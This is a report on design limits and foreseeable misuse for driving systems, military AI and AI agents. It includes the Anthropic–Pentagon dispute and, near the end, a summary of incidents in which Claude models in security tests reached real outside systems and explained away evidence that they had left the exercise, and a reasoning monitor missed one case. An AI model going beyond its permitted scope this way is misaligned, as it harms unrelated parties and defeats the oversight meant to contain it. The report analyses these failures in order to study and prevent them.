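A state that accepts fixed limits may have to fight one that does not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from the 1997 landmine treaty after Russia, which had never joined it, invaded Ukraine. They decided that remaining bound by it had become too dangerous.

Supporters of a treaty can point to the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted in 1995 under the same convention they now use for talks on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. But autonomous drones may be more useful than blinding lasers ever were, because they can finish an attack even when an enemy jams the radio link to the pilot.

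The disadvantage of complying alone also depends on the limit. The ICRC's proposals would barely affect the warship in the example, because a missile is military by nature and nobody is aboard it. They would be a much greater disadvantage in a ground war in which drones search for and attack soldiers. A state's duties towards civilians do not lapse when its enemy breaks the law, but that principle may not persuade a government that expects to lose soldiers because of a rule its opponent ignores.

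Fixed limits can also fail against an attack that nobody planned for. Suppose the enemy sends 30 cheap drones at 50 metres a second instead of missiles. The gun ignores them, as it ignored the light aircraft, because they fly below its speed threshold. The officer could lower the threshold, but then the gun might shoot down the next light aircraft. No setting based on speed alone avoids both errors. A treaty that limits the gun to targets that are military by nature could also prevent the officer from leaving the drones to it, because commercial drones fitted with explosives might not qualify.

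Under the ICRC's limits, the crew could still defend the ship by having a person select the drones as targets, but that may be too slow when 30 arrive together. This possible delay is the best argument for letting commanders widen some limits in an emergency, and it applies mainly to weapons that defend against objects. It gives little reason to drop limits on duration or area, which restrict the damage when the assumptions behind an attack are wrong. Surprises in battle, which Israel cited against the draft, are a reason to have such limits.

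### Limits in suppliers' contracts

While there is no treaty, a supplier can try to set its own limits. The best-known attempt led to a dispute in early 2026 between the Department of Defense and Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and it refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted terms that permitted any lawful use.

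Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential for defence, but said that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He offered to work with the Pentagon to improve the models. In effect, Anthropic declared an ODD for its model that excluded this use.

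The Pentagon said that it had no interest in using AI for weapons without human involvement, but that no company could dictate its operational decisions. It held that existing law and policy already governed such weapons, and that a commander could not depend on a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. It later argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a conflict.

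On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided who should set the limits on a military AI system. The White House memorandum of June made the government's view official policy.

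OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. By its account, the contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is only as strict as those requirements. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI also said that its models would run only on cloud servers, not on the weapons themselves. This built-in limit would keep the models out of a drone that has to work without a connection, but not necessarily out of a connected system that chooses targets for other weapons.

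A contractual limit without technical enforcement has some of the weaknesses of Tesla's manual. It works only if the customer obeys it, and the supplier may have little means of checking what happens on a classified network. Breaking a contract has legal consequences that ignoring a manual usually does not, but the supplier would first have to discover the breach.

The Pentagon's objection about authority also has some merit. Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and company executives are not responsible for the country's defence. Anthropic's supporters can reply that refusing to sell something for one purpose is not governing, because the government can still buy from someone else, as it did. This reply is weaker once the military depends on a product it cannot quickly replace.

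The supplier's better argument is that a developer may know more than its customer about how its model fails. For the same reason, the NTSB wants carmakers to limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for. A developer's knowledge supports a duty to tell the government about those failures and a right to refuse uses it believes are unsafe. It is a much weaker reason to let the developer interfere with a mission after the government has accepted the risk. The public also cannot count on a developer's limits to last, because the developer can drop them to win a contract, whereas a state that wants to leave a treaty normally has to give notice.

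## How foreseeable misuse is assessed

Developers have to work out how people will misuse a system as well as how it can fail. Engineers have written definitions and procedures for assessing misuse, mainly for cars and medical devices. These documents agree that developers must plan for ordinary human weakness, but they differ on how far to plan for people who break the rules on purpose.

### What the definitions include

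*Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a guide for people who write safety standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This covers all types of user, including children and older people. Under the guide, suppliers should design for behaviour they can predict, even if they feel that customers are using the product wrongly.

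ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard ISO 14971, has almost the same definition. Its notes add that users may be professionals and that misuse may be intentional.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers dangers in cars that arise although nothing has broken, for example because the braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle. The standard divides misuse by its effect. Direct misuse can trigger dangerous behaviour by the car, as when a driver uses a motorway function in a town and the car does not stop at a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes harm more likely or more serious without changing what the car does, as when a driver falls asleep and cannot correct the car's errors.

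In one of ISO 21448's examples, someone is hurt only if a condition makes the system steer wrongly while the driver is not paying attention and another condition stops the driver monitoring camera from detecting the inattention. The San Antonio crash, in which brief glances at the road kept restarting the camera's count, had a similar pattern. The standard treats a camera's inability to detect foreseeable inattention as a shortcoming of the product, so a developer that follows the standard cannot blame such a crash on the driver alone.

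The standard leaves out "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. Feature abuse is hard to distinguish from misuse. A driver who knows the manual and still switches on a motorway function in a town acts deliberately, yet ISO lists activation outside the ODD as direct misuse, with no exception for drivers who know the function's limits. The distinction seems to depend on the word "clearly", which the standard does not define.

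IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), the usability standard IEC 62366-1, separates mistakes that people make during normal use from abnormal use, such as sabotage, recklessness or deliberate disregard of safety information. But a deliberate violation is abnormal only if the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control the risk through the user interface. The category of abnormal use therefore shrinks as technology improves, because an act that no affordable sensor could once detect may later be easy to detect. When use is abnormal, the manufacturer must still consider remedies outside the interface.

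The medical-device standard IEC 62366-1 is about people who mean well and make mistakes, while ISO 14971 also covers people who predictably ignore the instructions. The Johner Institute, a medical-device consultancy, calls the first kind of person a "good user" and the second a "bad user".

Article 3(13) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The reference to other systems is a useful addition, since a supervisor may be relying on one program to check another. The rest of the definition is close to circular, because it explains foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behaviour.

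These documents differ widely in how they treat a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. The table applies each definition to that driver, although the two medical standards do not govern cars.

| Document | Does the weight count? |
|---|---|
| Guide 51 | Yes, because the behaviour is easy to predict |
| ISO 14971 | Yes, because foreseeable misuse can be intentional |
| ISO 21448 | Probably not, because the driver deliberately and clearly violates the intended use |
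| IEC 62366-1 | It is abnormal use, unless a better sensor or a camera would be a reasonable remedy |
| AI Act | Probably, because the definition has no exception for deliberate acts |

The only standard in the table written for cars is thus the one most likely to exclude this driver. It is hard to justify that exclusion by calling the behaviour unpredictable, since the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety already tests cars for resistance to the trick. A better argument, that a developer cannot stop everyone determined to cheat, justifies limiting what the developer must do about the behaviour, but the developer should still have to consider it.

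### The duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act uses the definition to set legal duties for developers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps manage road traffic or power supplies and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

- **Article 9** requires developers to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and test the system against measures they have chosen in advance. They must first reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control what remains, and provide information and, where appropriate, training.
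- **Article 13** requires instructions that describe the known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can supervise effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The aim is to reduce risks from foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use.

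Article 14 is the most demanding of these for a human-supervised system. It requires the developer to design the system so that the supervisor has a real chance of catching the error, not just to name a supervisor as the safeguard.

Articles 9, 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not apply directly to cars or weapons. Article 2(3) excludes AI developed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A ship's automatic gun is therefore outside the Act, but a drone detector sold to both an army and an airport could be covered at the airport. Cars have their own safety laws, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

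The articles do not yet bind anyone else either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The same regulation moved industrial machinery into the same group as cars, but requires the Commission to write equivalent rules for machinery by August 2028.

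A system already on the market on its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives developers some reason not to change an old design, even if field data has shown how people misuse it.

### The steps of an assessment

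The standards use different definitions but lead to broadly similar procedures. An assessment can start with a list of the supervisor's specific tasks, because "supervise the system" is too vague to test. For a motorway driving system, the developer would ask how a person might skip each task, do it at the wrong time or defeat the safeguard that enforces it.

| Task | Skipped | Mistimed | Defeated |
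|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the road is suitable | Driver switches on out of habit | Driver notices the junctions miles after the motorway ends | Driver presses the accelerator to exceed a speed cap |
| Watch the road | Driver reads the navigation screen | Driver looks up after the car ahead has swerved | Driver holds a phone where the camera mistakes it for the road |
| Respond to alerts | Driver ignores the chime | Driver waits for the last alert each time | Driver hangs a weight on the wheel |
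| Brake for a missed obstacle | Driver expects the car to brake | Driver brakes too late | Driver has switched off emergency braking |

Several of these misuses are known from crashes, which makes the list easier to write now than in 2015. A developer of a new kind of system has to rely more on imagination and on studies of similar products.

The next step is to find out what people do with the system. IEC 62366-1 calls for repeated tests during development to find weaknesses in the interface and unexpected mistakes, then a final test for evidence that people can use the finished interface safely. For a driving system, the participants should be ordinary owners rather than the company's engineers, and the workload should include everyday demands such as children in the back seat and a missed exit.

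Tests with few drivers usually find common errors but often miss rare ones. If one driver in five fails to brake for an obstacle, a test with 15 drivers has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one who fails. If one driver in a thousand holds a phone in front of the camera, the same test has a 1.5 per cent chance of including one, although there would be about a thousand such drivers among a million owners.

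The developer then estimates how often each kind of misuse will occur and lead to harm, using records from earlier models and studies of everyday driving. An absence of accidents in testing is weak evidence of low risk. To be 95 per cent confident that a hazard arises on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips, a developer needs about 30,000 comparable trips in which it does not arise. Guide 51 warns that few past accidents do not necessarily mean a low risk.

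ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the level. ISO 21448 suggests that a carmaker might derive a level from traffic statistics, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres. Manufacturers therefore have a good deal of freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable, much as they do when they define their own ODDs.

When a risk is too high, the ISO/IEC guide requires remedies to be considered in a fixed order: safer design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For a driving system, sensors that can detect crossing traffic belong in the first group, driver monitoring in the second and the owner's manual in the third. A geofence could count as either of the first two. Under the guide, information must not replace a design measure or guard that the supplier could reasonably provide, which is close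 to the NTSB's position and hard to reconcile with Tesla's. But the guide is written for people who write standards and does not bind Tesla, and the word "reasonably" leaves room for argument about cost.

Remedies can create new risks, such as the overconfidence that a geofence may encourage, so the developer has to assess them too.

After release, the developer compares its estimates with how drivers use the system. If it expected drivers to ignore alerts on 1 trip in 1,000 and the cars record 1 in 50, the earlier conclusions no longer hold, even if nobody has crashed.

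### Finding failures in a defence system

The same steps suit weapons, but the operator and machine work together faster, and their work is harder to divide into separate tasks. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for high-stakes systems such as military command and control. "Left shifting" means doing the analysis earlier, while the design is still easy to change.

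The method has five steps. Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, each as a repeating cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. They mark every point where information passes from one to the other, and check each point against a general list of possible failures. They then restate those failures for the particular system and trace each one to its causes and effects.

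Analysts list possible failures by both the human and the machine. For the human, they ask whether the person will use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it. For the machine, they ask whether its output is accurate, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether the same input always produces the same output. They also ask whether a small change in the input can change the output a lot, whether the machine indicates the confidence level of its output, and how well it performs at the edge of its design conditions.

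Larwood and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented tool that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. They took the idea from an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In their example, a controller who cannot understand a recommendation in time may ignore the tool, even when it is right, or accept the recommendation anyway. The same fault can therefore lead to opposite errors, so telling operators to trust the machine more, or less, would reduce one error but increase the other.

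The method is easy to apply to the warship's gun. Suppose the display marks each approaching object as a threat or not a threat, and small changes in an object's speed make the mark flicker between the two. An officer who stops trusting the display might switch the gun off just before a real missile arrives. Another might ignore the flickering and let the gun fire at a friendly jet.

A designer could steady the display by requiring a larger change in speed before the mark switches. The officer would then see fewer false changes, but a real change would take longer to appear. With a missile about 13 seconds away, a two-second delay would take up much of the time available. The developer would have to test whether the officer makes better decisions with a steadier display or one that shows changes sooner.

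Larwood and colleagues give no trial results and no way to estimate how often each failure happens. They include outputs that a person cannot understand in time but leave a fuller analysis of timing for later work, which is a serious gap for a weapon whose supervisor has only seconds to respond. Their method is useful for deciding what to test but cannot replace testing.

### A worked example with invented numbers

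Suppose that drivers make 100 million trips a year with a driving system. All the figures in this example are invented.

1. On 2 per cent of trips, or 2 million, the driver uses the system outside its design conditions.
2. On 1 in 10,000 of those trips, the car meets a hazard that the system misses. That makes 200 hazards.
3. In 1 in 5 of those cases, the driver does not correct the error. The result is 40 crashes.

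Guide 51 similarly divides the probability of harm into exposure to a hazard, the occurrence of a dangerous event and the chance of avoiding harm. Because the calculation multiplies the three rates, halving any one of them halves the number of crashes.

| Change | Possible remedy | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40 |
| 1 per cent of trips outside the design conditions | Geofence | 20 |
| 1 in 20,000 of those trips meets a missed hazard | Better sensors | 20 |
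| 1 in 10 missed hazards goes uncorrected | Better driver monitoring | 20 |
| Any two of these changes | Two remedies | 10 |
| All three changes | Three remedies | 5 |

On these figures, the developer could simply choose the cheapest remedy. But a change in one factor usually changes the others.

Some of the trips outside the design conditions are more dangerous than others. Suppose that half of them, 1 million, are on roads with crossing traffic and account for 180 of the 200 missed hazards, while the other million are on quiet roads and account for 20. A geofence that stops only one of these groups halves the number of trips outside the design conditions, but it leaves 4 crashes if it stops the first group and 36 if it stops the second.

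Better sensors can make drivers less careful, because drivers who see the system fail less often may watch the road less. Suppose a system misses 200 hazards and drivers fail to correct 1 in 5 of these errors, resulting in 40 crashes. If better sensors halve the missed hazards to 100 but drivers then fail to correct 2 in 5, there are still 40 crashes. Automation complacency could in principle cancel the whole benefit, although this hypothetical example is not evidence that it would.

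The drivers who use a system outside its design conditions may also be the ones who pay the least attention. A developer might test careful volunteers, find that they miss only 1 hazard in 20, and predict 10 crashes. If the people who use the system on unsuitable roads miss 1 in 5, there will be 40 crashes.

The example also leaves out the other 98 million trips. If the system misses a hazard on only 1 in a million of those, and drivers again fail to correct 1 in 5 of these misses, there will be about 20 more crashes, none of which a geofence would prevent. The San Antonio crash was of this type, and an assessment that counted only use outside the design conditions would have missed it.

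### Hindsight and misuse that appears after release

Misuse that led to a crash tends to look obvious afterward, a valid concern that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised in Tesla's appeal. The best protection is a dated record, written before release, of the misuse the developer considered, how common it expected each kind to be, and why it chose its remedies. Outsiders can then judge the developer's reasoning by what was known at the time.

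A record of foreseeable misuse can hurt the developer in court if it shows that the company predicted a danger and did little about it. A company might therefore prefer not to look for dangers, unless the law also holds it responsible for those it could have foreseen.

An owner's manual can show which misuses a manufacturer had considered by the time it was published. Tesla's instructions ruled out using Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, so the company had evidently thought about drivers using it there. The warning does not prove that Tesla expected this to happen often, since manuals also warn of remote possibilities, but it makes it difficult to argue that nobody could have imagined it.

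Some misuse appears only after release. Complacency takes time to develop, so a one-hour test will probably miss it. Drivers also learn tricks from each other, such as from online videos of people asleep in moving cars. A software update can change what drivers expect the system to do. In 2022, ISO added a section to ISO 21448 on monitoring cars in use. Under IEC 62366-1, evidence from devices in use can overturn the presumption that an interface is safe.

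Developers have to decide how many reports make a kind of misuse foreseeable. The Johner Institute considers one occurrence enough. That seems too strict for a product with many users. Over 100 million trips, something that happens on one trip in a million will happen about 100 times, so nearly every kind of misuse would soon qualify. Yet a developer that waits for many reports may act too late, because most misuse causes no accident and nobody reports it. If owners report 1 incident in 100, five reports suggest about 500 incidents.

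A developer's response to misuse should grow with the evidence and the possible harm. A single report of a dangerous trick should lead the developer to search its records for others. Similar reports from unconnected users show that the behaviour is predictable, and the developer should then reassess the design. By the time of the Key Largo crash in April 2019, Tesla had the NTSB's report on the Williston crash, and the Delray Beach crash had happened the previous month. Use of Autopilot on roads with cross traffic was clearly foreseeable by then, whatever Tesla could have expected in 2015.

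Misuse can also become foreseeable for a particular person. McGee's car had recorded 22 strikeouts before the trip on which he crashed. His behaviour may have been unusual among owners, but a system with access to that history could have predicted that he was likely to repeat it.

European law now requires action on reported misuse in one narrow area. Since 2 December 2026, a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, has covered some systems whose developers did not intend this. Developers must have reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse and must correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Such misuse includes attempts to get round the safeguards, which ISO 21448 would probably treat as feature abuse in a car. The ban does not concern driving or weapons, but it shows that lawmakers can treat the defeat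 of a safeguard as foreseeable.

### Time pressure as a test condition

A supervisor usually has to intervene because the machine has already made a mistake, often with little time to respond. A test in which participants know what will go wrong and can think about it calmly therefore does not measure how they would respond in real use. The developer should assume that the failure will come without warning, while the supervisor is busy with something else, and with the least time to respond that the design allows.

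For many weapons, such pressure is part of the intended use. By the logic of IEC 62366-1, a hurried approval by an operator trying to do the job properly would be an error within normal use, which the manufacturer should find in testing and try to prevent through design. Armed forces should therefore test how trained operators respond when several targets appear at once.

No test can fully reproduce combat or an imminent crash, and people who know they are being watched tend to behave better than usual. Test results will therefore probably be too favourable, and a design that barely passes should count as doubtful. If many competent supervisors fail even in the test, another warning is unlikely to help. The developer has to give them more time, make the system safe without their intervention, or narrow the conditions in which it will run.

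## Whether a system can detect that it has left its design conditions

A developer can keep a system within its design conditions only if those conditions are precise enough to check and the system can check them. Both requirements are easier to meet for road type than for weather, and hardest to meet for AI software that people use for almost anything.

### Writing the limits down

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) gives developers a structured list of conditions they can use to build an ODD. The list covers fixed surroundings, such as junctions and lane markings; environmental conditions, such as rain, dust and light; and moving elements, including other traffic and the vehicle itself.

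Every condition in the ODD needs an objective measure. A developer whose system copes only with light rain should specify rainfall of less than 2.5 mm an hour. If the developer lists only "rainfall", the ODD includes a cloudburst, because a general entry covers every more specific condition under it. Everything inside a listed zone also belongs to the ODD unless the developer excludes it. A carmaker that listed the motorway network as a zone would therefore include its roadworks, such as those in the Philadelphia crash.

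Conditions can also depend on one another. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h would leave its ODD when the rain began, but it could return by slowing down. A limit can include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain, so that a brief shower need not end the trip.

ISO acknowledges that no practical list will cover everything a vehicle might meet. The standard requires a system to be able to compare current conditions with its ODD and predict an exit early enough to respond, but it sets no requirements for how to monitor each condition.

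ISO 34503 is mainly for Levels 3 and 4, where the car must enforce its own limits. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, sets requirements for driving at the boundaries of the ODD. For Level 2, the introduction to UN Regulation 171 states that a system may not recognise some environmental conditions and that the driver is expected to remain in control.

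### Detecting a change in conditions

A system can use a geofence to check the road ahead as well as the car's present position. At 70 mph, it can give about 32 seconds' notice of the end of a motorway 1 km away. But satellite positions can be several metres out, which may be enough to place a car on the motorway when it is on a service road beside it.

A system needs sensors to detect weather outside its design conditions. A typical rain sensor shines infrared light at the windscreen and measures how much of it the drops scatter. It detects water on the glass, so spray from a lorry can look like heavy rain. For lane markings, the camera's software can assign a confidence score to each line, and the system can respond when that score falls. This fails if the software gives a high score to the wrong line, such as an old marking or a strip of tar. Sensors may also detect a hazard only shortly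 before the car reaches it. If a fog bank becomes detectable only from 100 metres away, a car at 70 mph reaches it in about three seconds.

A developer can use a statistical monitor to detect conditions that nobody thought to list. It compares the current sensor data with the data from training or testing, and raises an alarm when the two differ greatly. But unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of danger. A lorry with unusual paintwork might set off the alarm even though the car handles it well. The road in the Williston crash, by contrast, would probably have looked like an ordinary dual carriageway until a lorry turned across it.

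### Deriving the limits from data

Developers can also use statistics to draw the boundary itself. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method for doing this at the German Aerospace Center. It has five main steps:

1. Collect records of valid operating conditions. Each record is a point in a space whose dimensions are quantities such as speed and height.
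2. Score a new condition against each record. The score is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they become less alike.
3. Combine the scores. If the individual scores are *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the combined score is 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…, so scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
4. If the developer knows of conditions that the ODD should exclude, shrink the influence of nearby records until those conditions score close to zero.
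5. Set a threshold for belonging to the ODD, using records held back for the purpose. The developer chooses what share of valid conditions the threshold may wrongly exclude.

A simpler method draws one outline around all the records, but the outline also encloses any gaps between them. In one test, Christensen and colleagues deliberately left out a region of conditions. The outline wrongly accepted 55 per cent of the test points in that region, while their method accepted 4 per cent. After they marked the region's points as excluded, their method's figure fell to 0.6 per cent.

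They also tried the method on the vertical and horizontal manoeuvre parts of an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. They had about 622,000 records for the vertical part and 386,000 for the horizontal part, and they tested each ODD on a million conditions with known classifications. When the method placed a condition inside the ODD, it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But with a threshold meant to exclude 10 per cent of conditions like those on record, it recognised only 59 per cent of the valid vertical conditions and 46 per cent of the valid horizontal ones. The records did not cover large parts of the true ODD. On these figures, about 60 per cent of the test conditions that the method rejected were valid.

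The method can also accept dangerous conditions, which is worse than the inconvenience of rejecting valid ones. Christensen and colleagues point out that unsafe conditions stay inside the ODD if they are recorded as valid. If Tesla had drawn Autopilot's boundary from its customers' uneventful trips, it would have included roads with crossing traffic. Someone still has to establish where a system is safe, because the method can only describe where it has operated.

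### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system is outside its ODD in 1 per cent of checks. A monitor detects 95 per cent of these cases but also raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the checks made inside the ODD. In 10,000 checks, the system is outside its ODD 100 times, and the monitor raises 95 correct alarms. It also raises 198 false alarms in the other 9,900 checks, so only 95 of its 293 alarms, or 32 per cent, are correct.

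The monitor is fairly accurate, but the system spends so much time inside its ODD that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. The table shows how the result changes when the share of exits the monitor catches stays at 95 per cent.

| Operation outside the ODD | False-alarm rate | Alarms in 10,000 checks | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1,130 | 84% |
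| 1% | 2% | 293 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 209 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 115 | 83% |

Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct alarms much more than catching more exits does. If the monitor caught 99 per cent of exits instead of 95, that share would rise only from 32 to 33 per cent. The table also shows that a good geofence increases the proportion of alarms from the car's other sensors that are false, because it prevents many exits and leaves fewer for those sensors to detect.

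At one check a second, 10,000 checks take less than three hours, so 198 false alarms would be more than one a minute. A developer could require two alarms in a row before the system responds. If the errors were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent and the detection rate from 95 to about 90 per cent, and about 96 per cent of the resulting alarms would be correct. In practice the gain would be smaller, because low sun that interferes with a sensor will probably still do so a second later. Waiting for the second alarm also delays the response by a second, in which the car travels 31 metres.

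False alarms matter most when each one makes a person take over. After several needless takeovers, a supervisor may check whether anything is wrong before responding to the next alarm, and so lose some of the time it was meant to provide. Others may switch the system off or look for a way to silence the alarms. A needless handover can also be dangerous, since an unprepared driver may brake or steer too hard.

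With the original figures, when the monitor gives no alert, the system is inside its ODD 99.95 per cent of the time. A supervisor who notices this has little reason to keep watching. But the Ford in the San Antonio crash was inside its ODD, so even a perfect monitor would have given no alert.

### Choosing a response

Under ISO 34503, a system that detects a problem with its conditions can refuse to start, switch to a reduced mode, ask a person to take over, or bring the vehicle to a safe state. A false alarm has much worse consequences with some of these responses than with others, so the developer can match the response to how likely the alarm is to be correct.

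Refusing to start usually causes little disruption, because the driver is already in control and keeps driving. Slowing from 70 to 60 mph adds less than nine seconds to each mile and requires nothing of the driver. It may also bring the car back inside an ODD whose speed limit depends on the weather. The combined score in Christensen and colleagues' method could trigger mild responses like this early, because it falls gradually as conditions become less familiar. A handover is reasonable when the alarm is probably right and the driver has time to respond.

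Stopping is the usual last resort, but a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle like the one the Ford hit in San Antonio. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is better, although the car must then drive itself there in conditions it was not designed for. Holding fire can be just as dangerous when a ship's gun faces an incoming missile.

### Design domains for AI agents

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks, such as editing code or handling a bank's payments. Road type and weather are irrelevant to these tasks, so researchers have proposed other ways to define the agents' operational design domains.

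In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed ODDs for AI in general. Each would specify the application, such as health or law, and the people involved, including those whose data the model uses. It would also list the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the groups that might suffer discrimination, and assets such as data and money. Developers and auditors would work through these categories to find hazards. The position paper reports no trial. The categories would help people assess risks in advance, but an agent could not measure most of them while it works in the way that a car can measure rain.

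*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme for banks. A bank would record how independently each agent acts, the work and customers it is for, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. In one example, an agent that writes code for a bank's internal systems may read code, run tests and propose changes, which a person must approve. It may not release software or alter access controls. The bank's claim that the agent is reliable expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

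The agent must also recognise work outside its domain, then halt, refuse the work or refer it to a person. The bank would have to show that the agent does this often enough, but the examples give no required rate. The proposal is a working draft with no test results.

Hsu and colleagues would also check what supervisors do in practice. If the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. A bank could occasionally insert a harmless but wrong proposal to see whether reviewers catch it. Unlike a car's SAE level, an agent's classification would therefore depend on the supervision it actually receives.

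Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, apply the idea to software that defends computer networks. Their ODD limits the systems an agent may act on, the times, the sensitivity of the data and the permitted responses. They give an example of the limits a company might set:

| Limit | Allowed | Not allowed by default |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Test machines and isolated accounts | Live access roles and services that customers use |
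| Times | Normal supervised operation and approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations and new releases |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data and trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic or isolate one machine | Cancel login credentials across the organisation |

If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the agent is only allowed to give advice until a person approves its actions. Strong evidence of a serious attack can temporarily widen the operational design domain, for example to let the agent isolate a live system. This could be valuable in an emergency, but gives attackers a reason to fake the evidence.

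Kang and colleagues have tested the scheme only on paper, against two invented incidents. In one, an agent sees many files being renamed, mistakes this for ransomware and cuts off a server. Staff are renaming the files as part of an approved migration, which the company forgot to include in the ODD. To avoid the mistake, the agent would have needed the maintenance schedule as well as what it could observe on the server.

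### Whether a general system has a domain

A general-purpose AI model might draft a contract, correct some code and answer a medical question within an hour. One objection is that nobody can list the conditions for which such a system was designed. Khlaaf agrees that assessing the whole model is impractical because it has so many possible uses, and proposes assessing each intended use separately. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. Hsu and colleagues likewise assess a deployment, meaning a particular model with particular tools, permissions and an accountable owner.

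This answer works well when the deployment restricts what the agent can do. For example, a coding agent without release permission cannot release software, even if someone asks it to. Like a geofence, this restriction does not depend on the agent's judgement.

Limits on subject matter are harder to enforce. Another of Hsu and colleagues' example agents examines alerts about customers who may be splitting up transactions or moving money rapidly, but terrorist financing is outside its domain. If an alert it is already examining turns out to involve terrorist financing, the agent has to detect the change, much as a self-driving car has to detect that the rain has become heavier.

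Several banks have platforms on which employees build their own agents, and Hsu and colleagues accept that these platforms have no fixed domain. They propose software-enforced limits on what any agent built there can do. For general systems, this seems more realistic than a list of design conditions, because blocking a payment is easier than judging whether a conversation is still about market research. But these limits do not prevent harm from permitted actions, such as giving bad medical advice.

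Assessing deployments also moves part of the duty from the developer to the organisation that uses the model, because that organisation chooses the tools and permissions.

### When an agent misjudges its surroundings

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents during security tests of Claude models. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet, and they gained access to real systems unrelated to the tests. The models were therefore outside the conditions the testers had intended, and their instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

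Some of the models explained away evidence that they were acting outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it was not. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's system but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

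An agent's own judgement is therefore a poor safeguard when recognising a limit would mean giving up its task. A second AI system may not help if it relies on the agent's account. Anthropic found that a monitor reading the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. Other monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in later tests.

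Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Isolation is much easier to check than whether a model has understood its situation. Before each exercise, a simple program could have tried to reach an outside address and blocked the test if the connection succeeded.

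## Whether warnings, driver monitoring and recalls reduce misuse on the road

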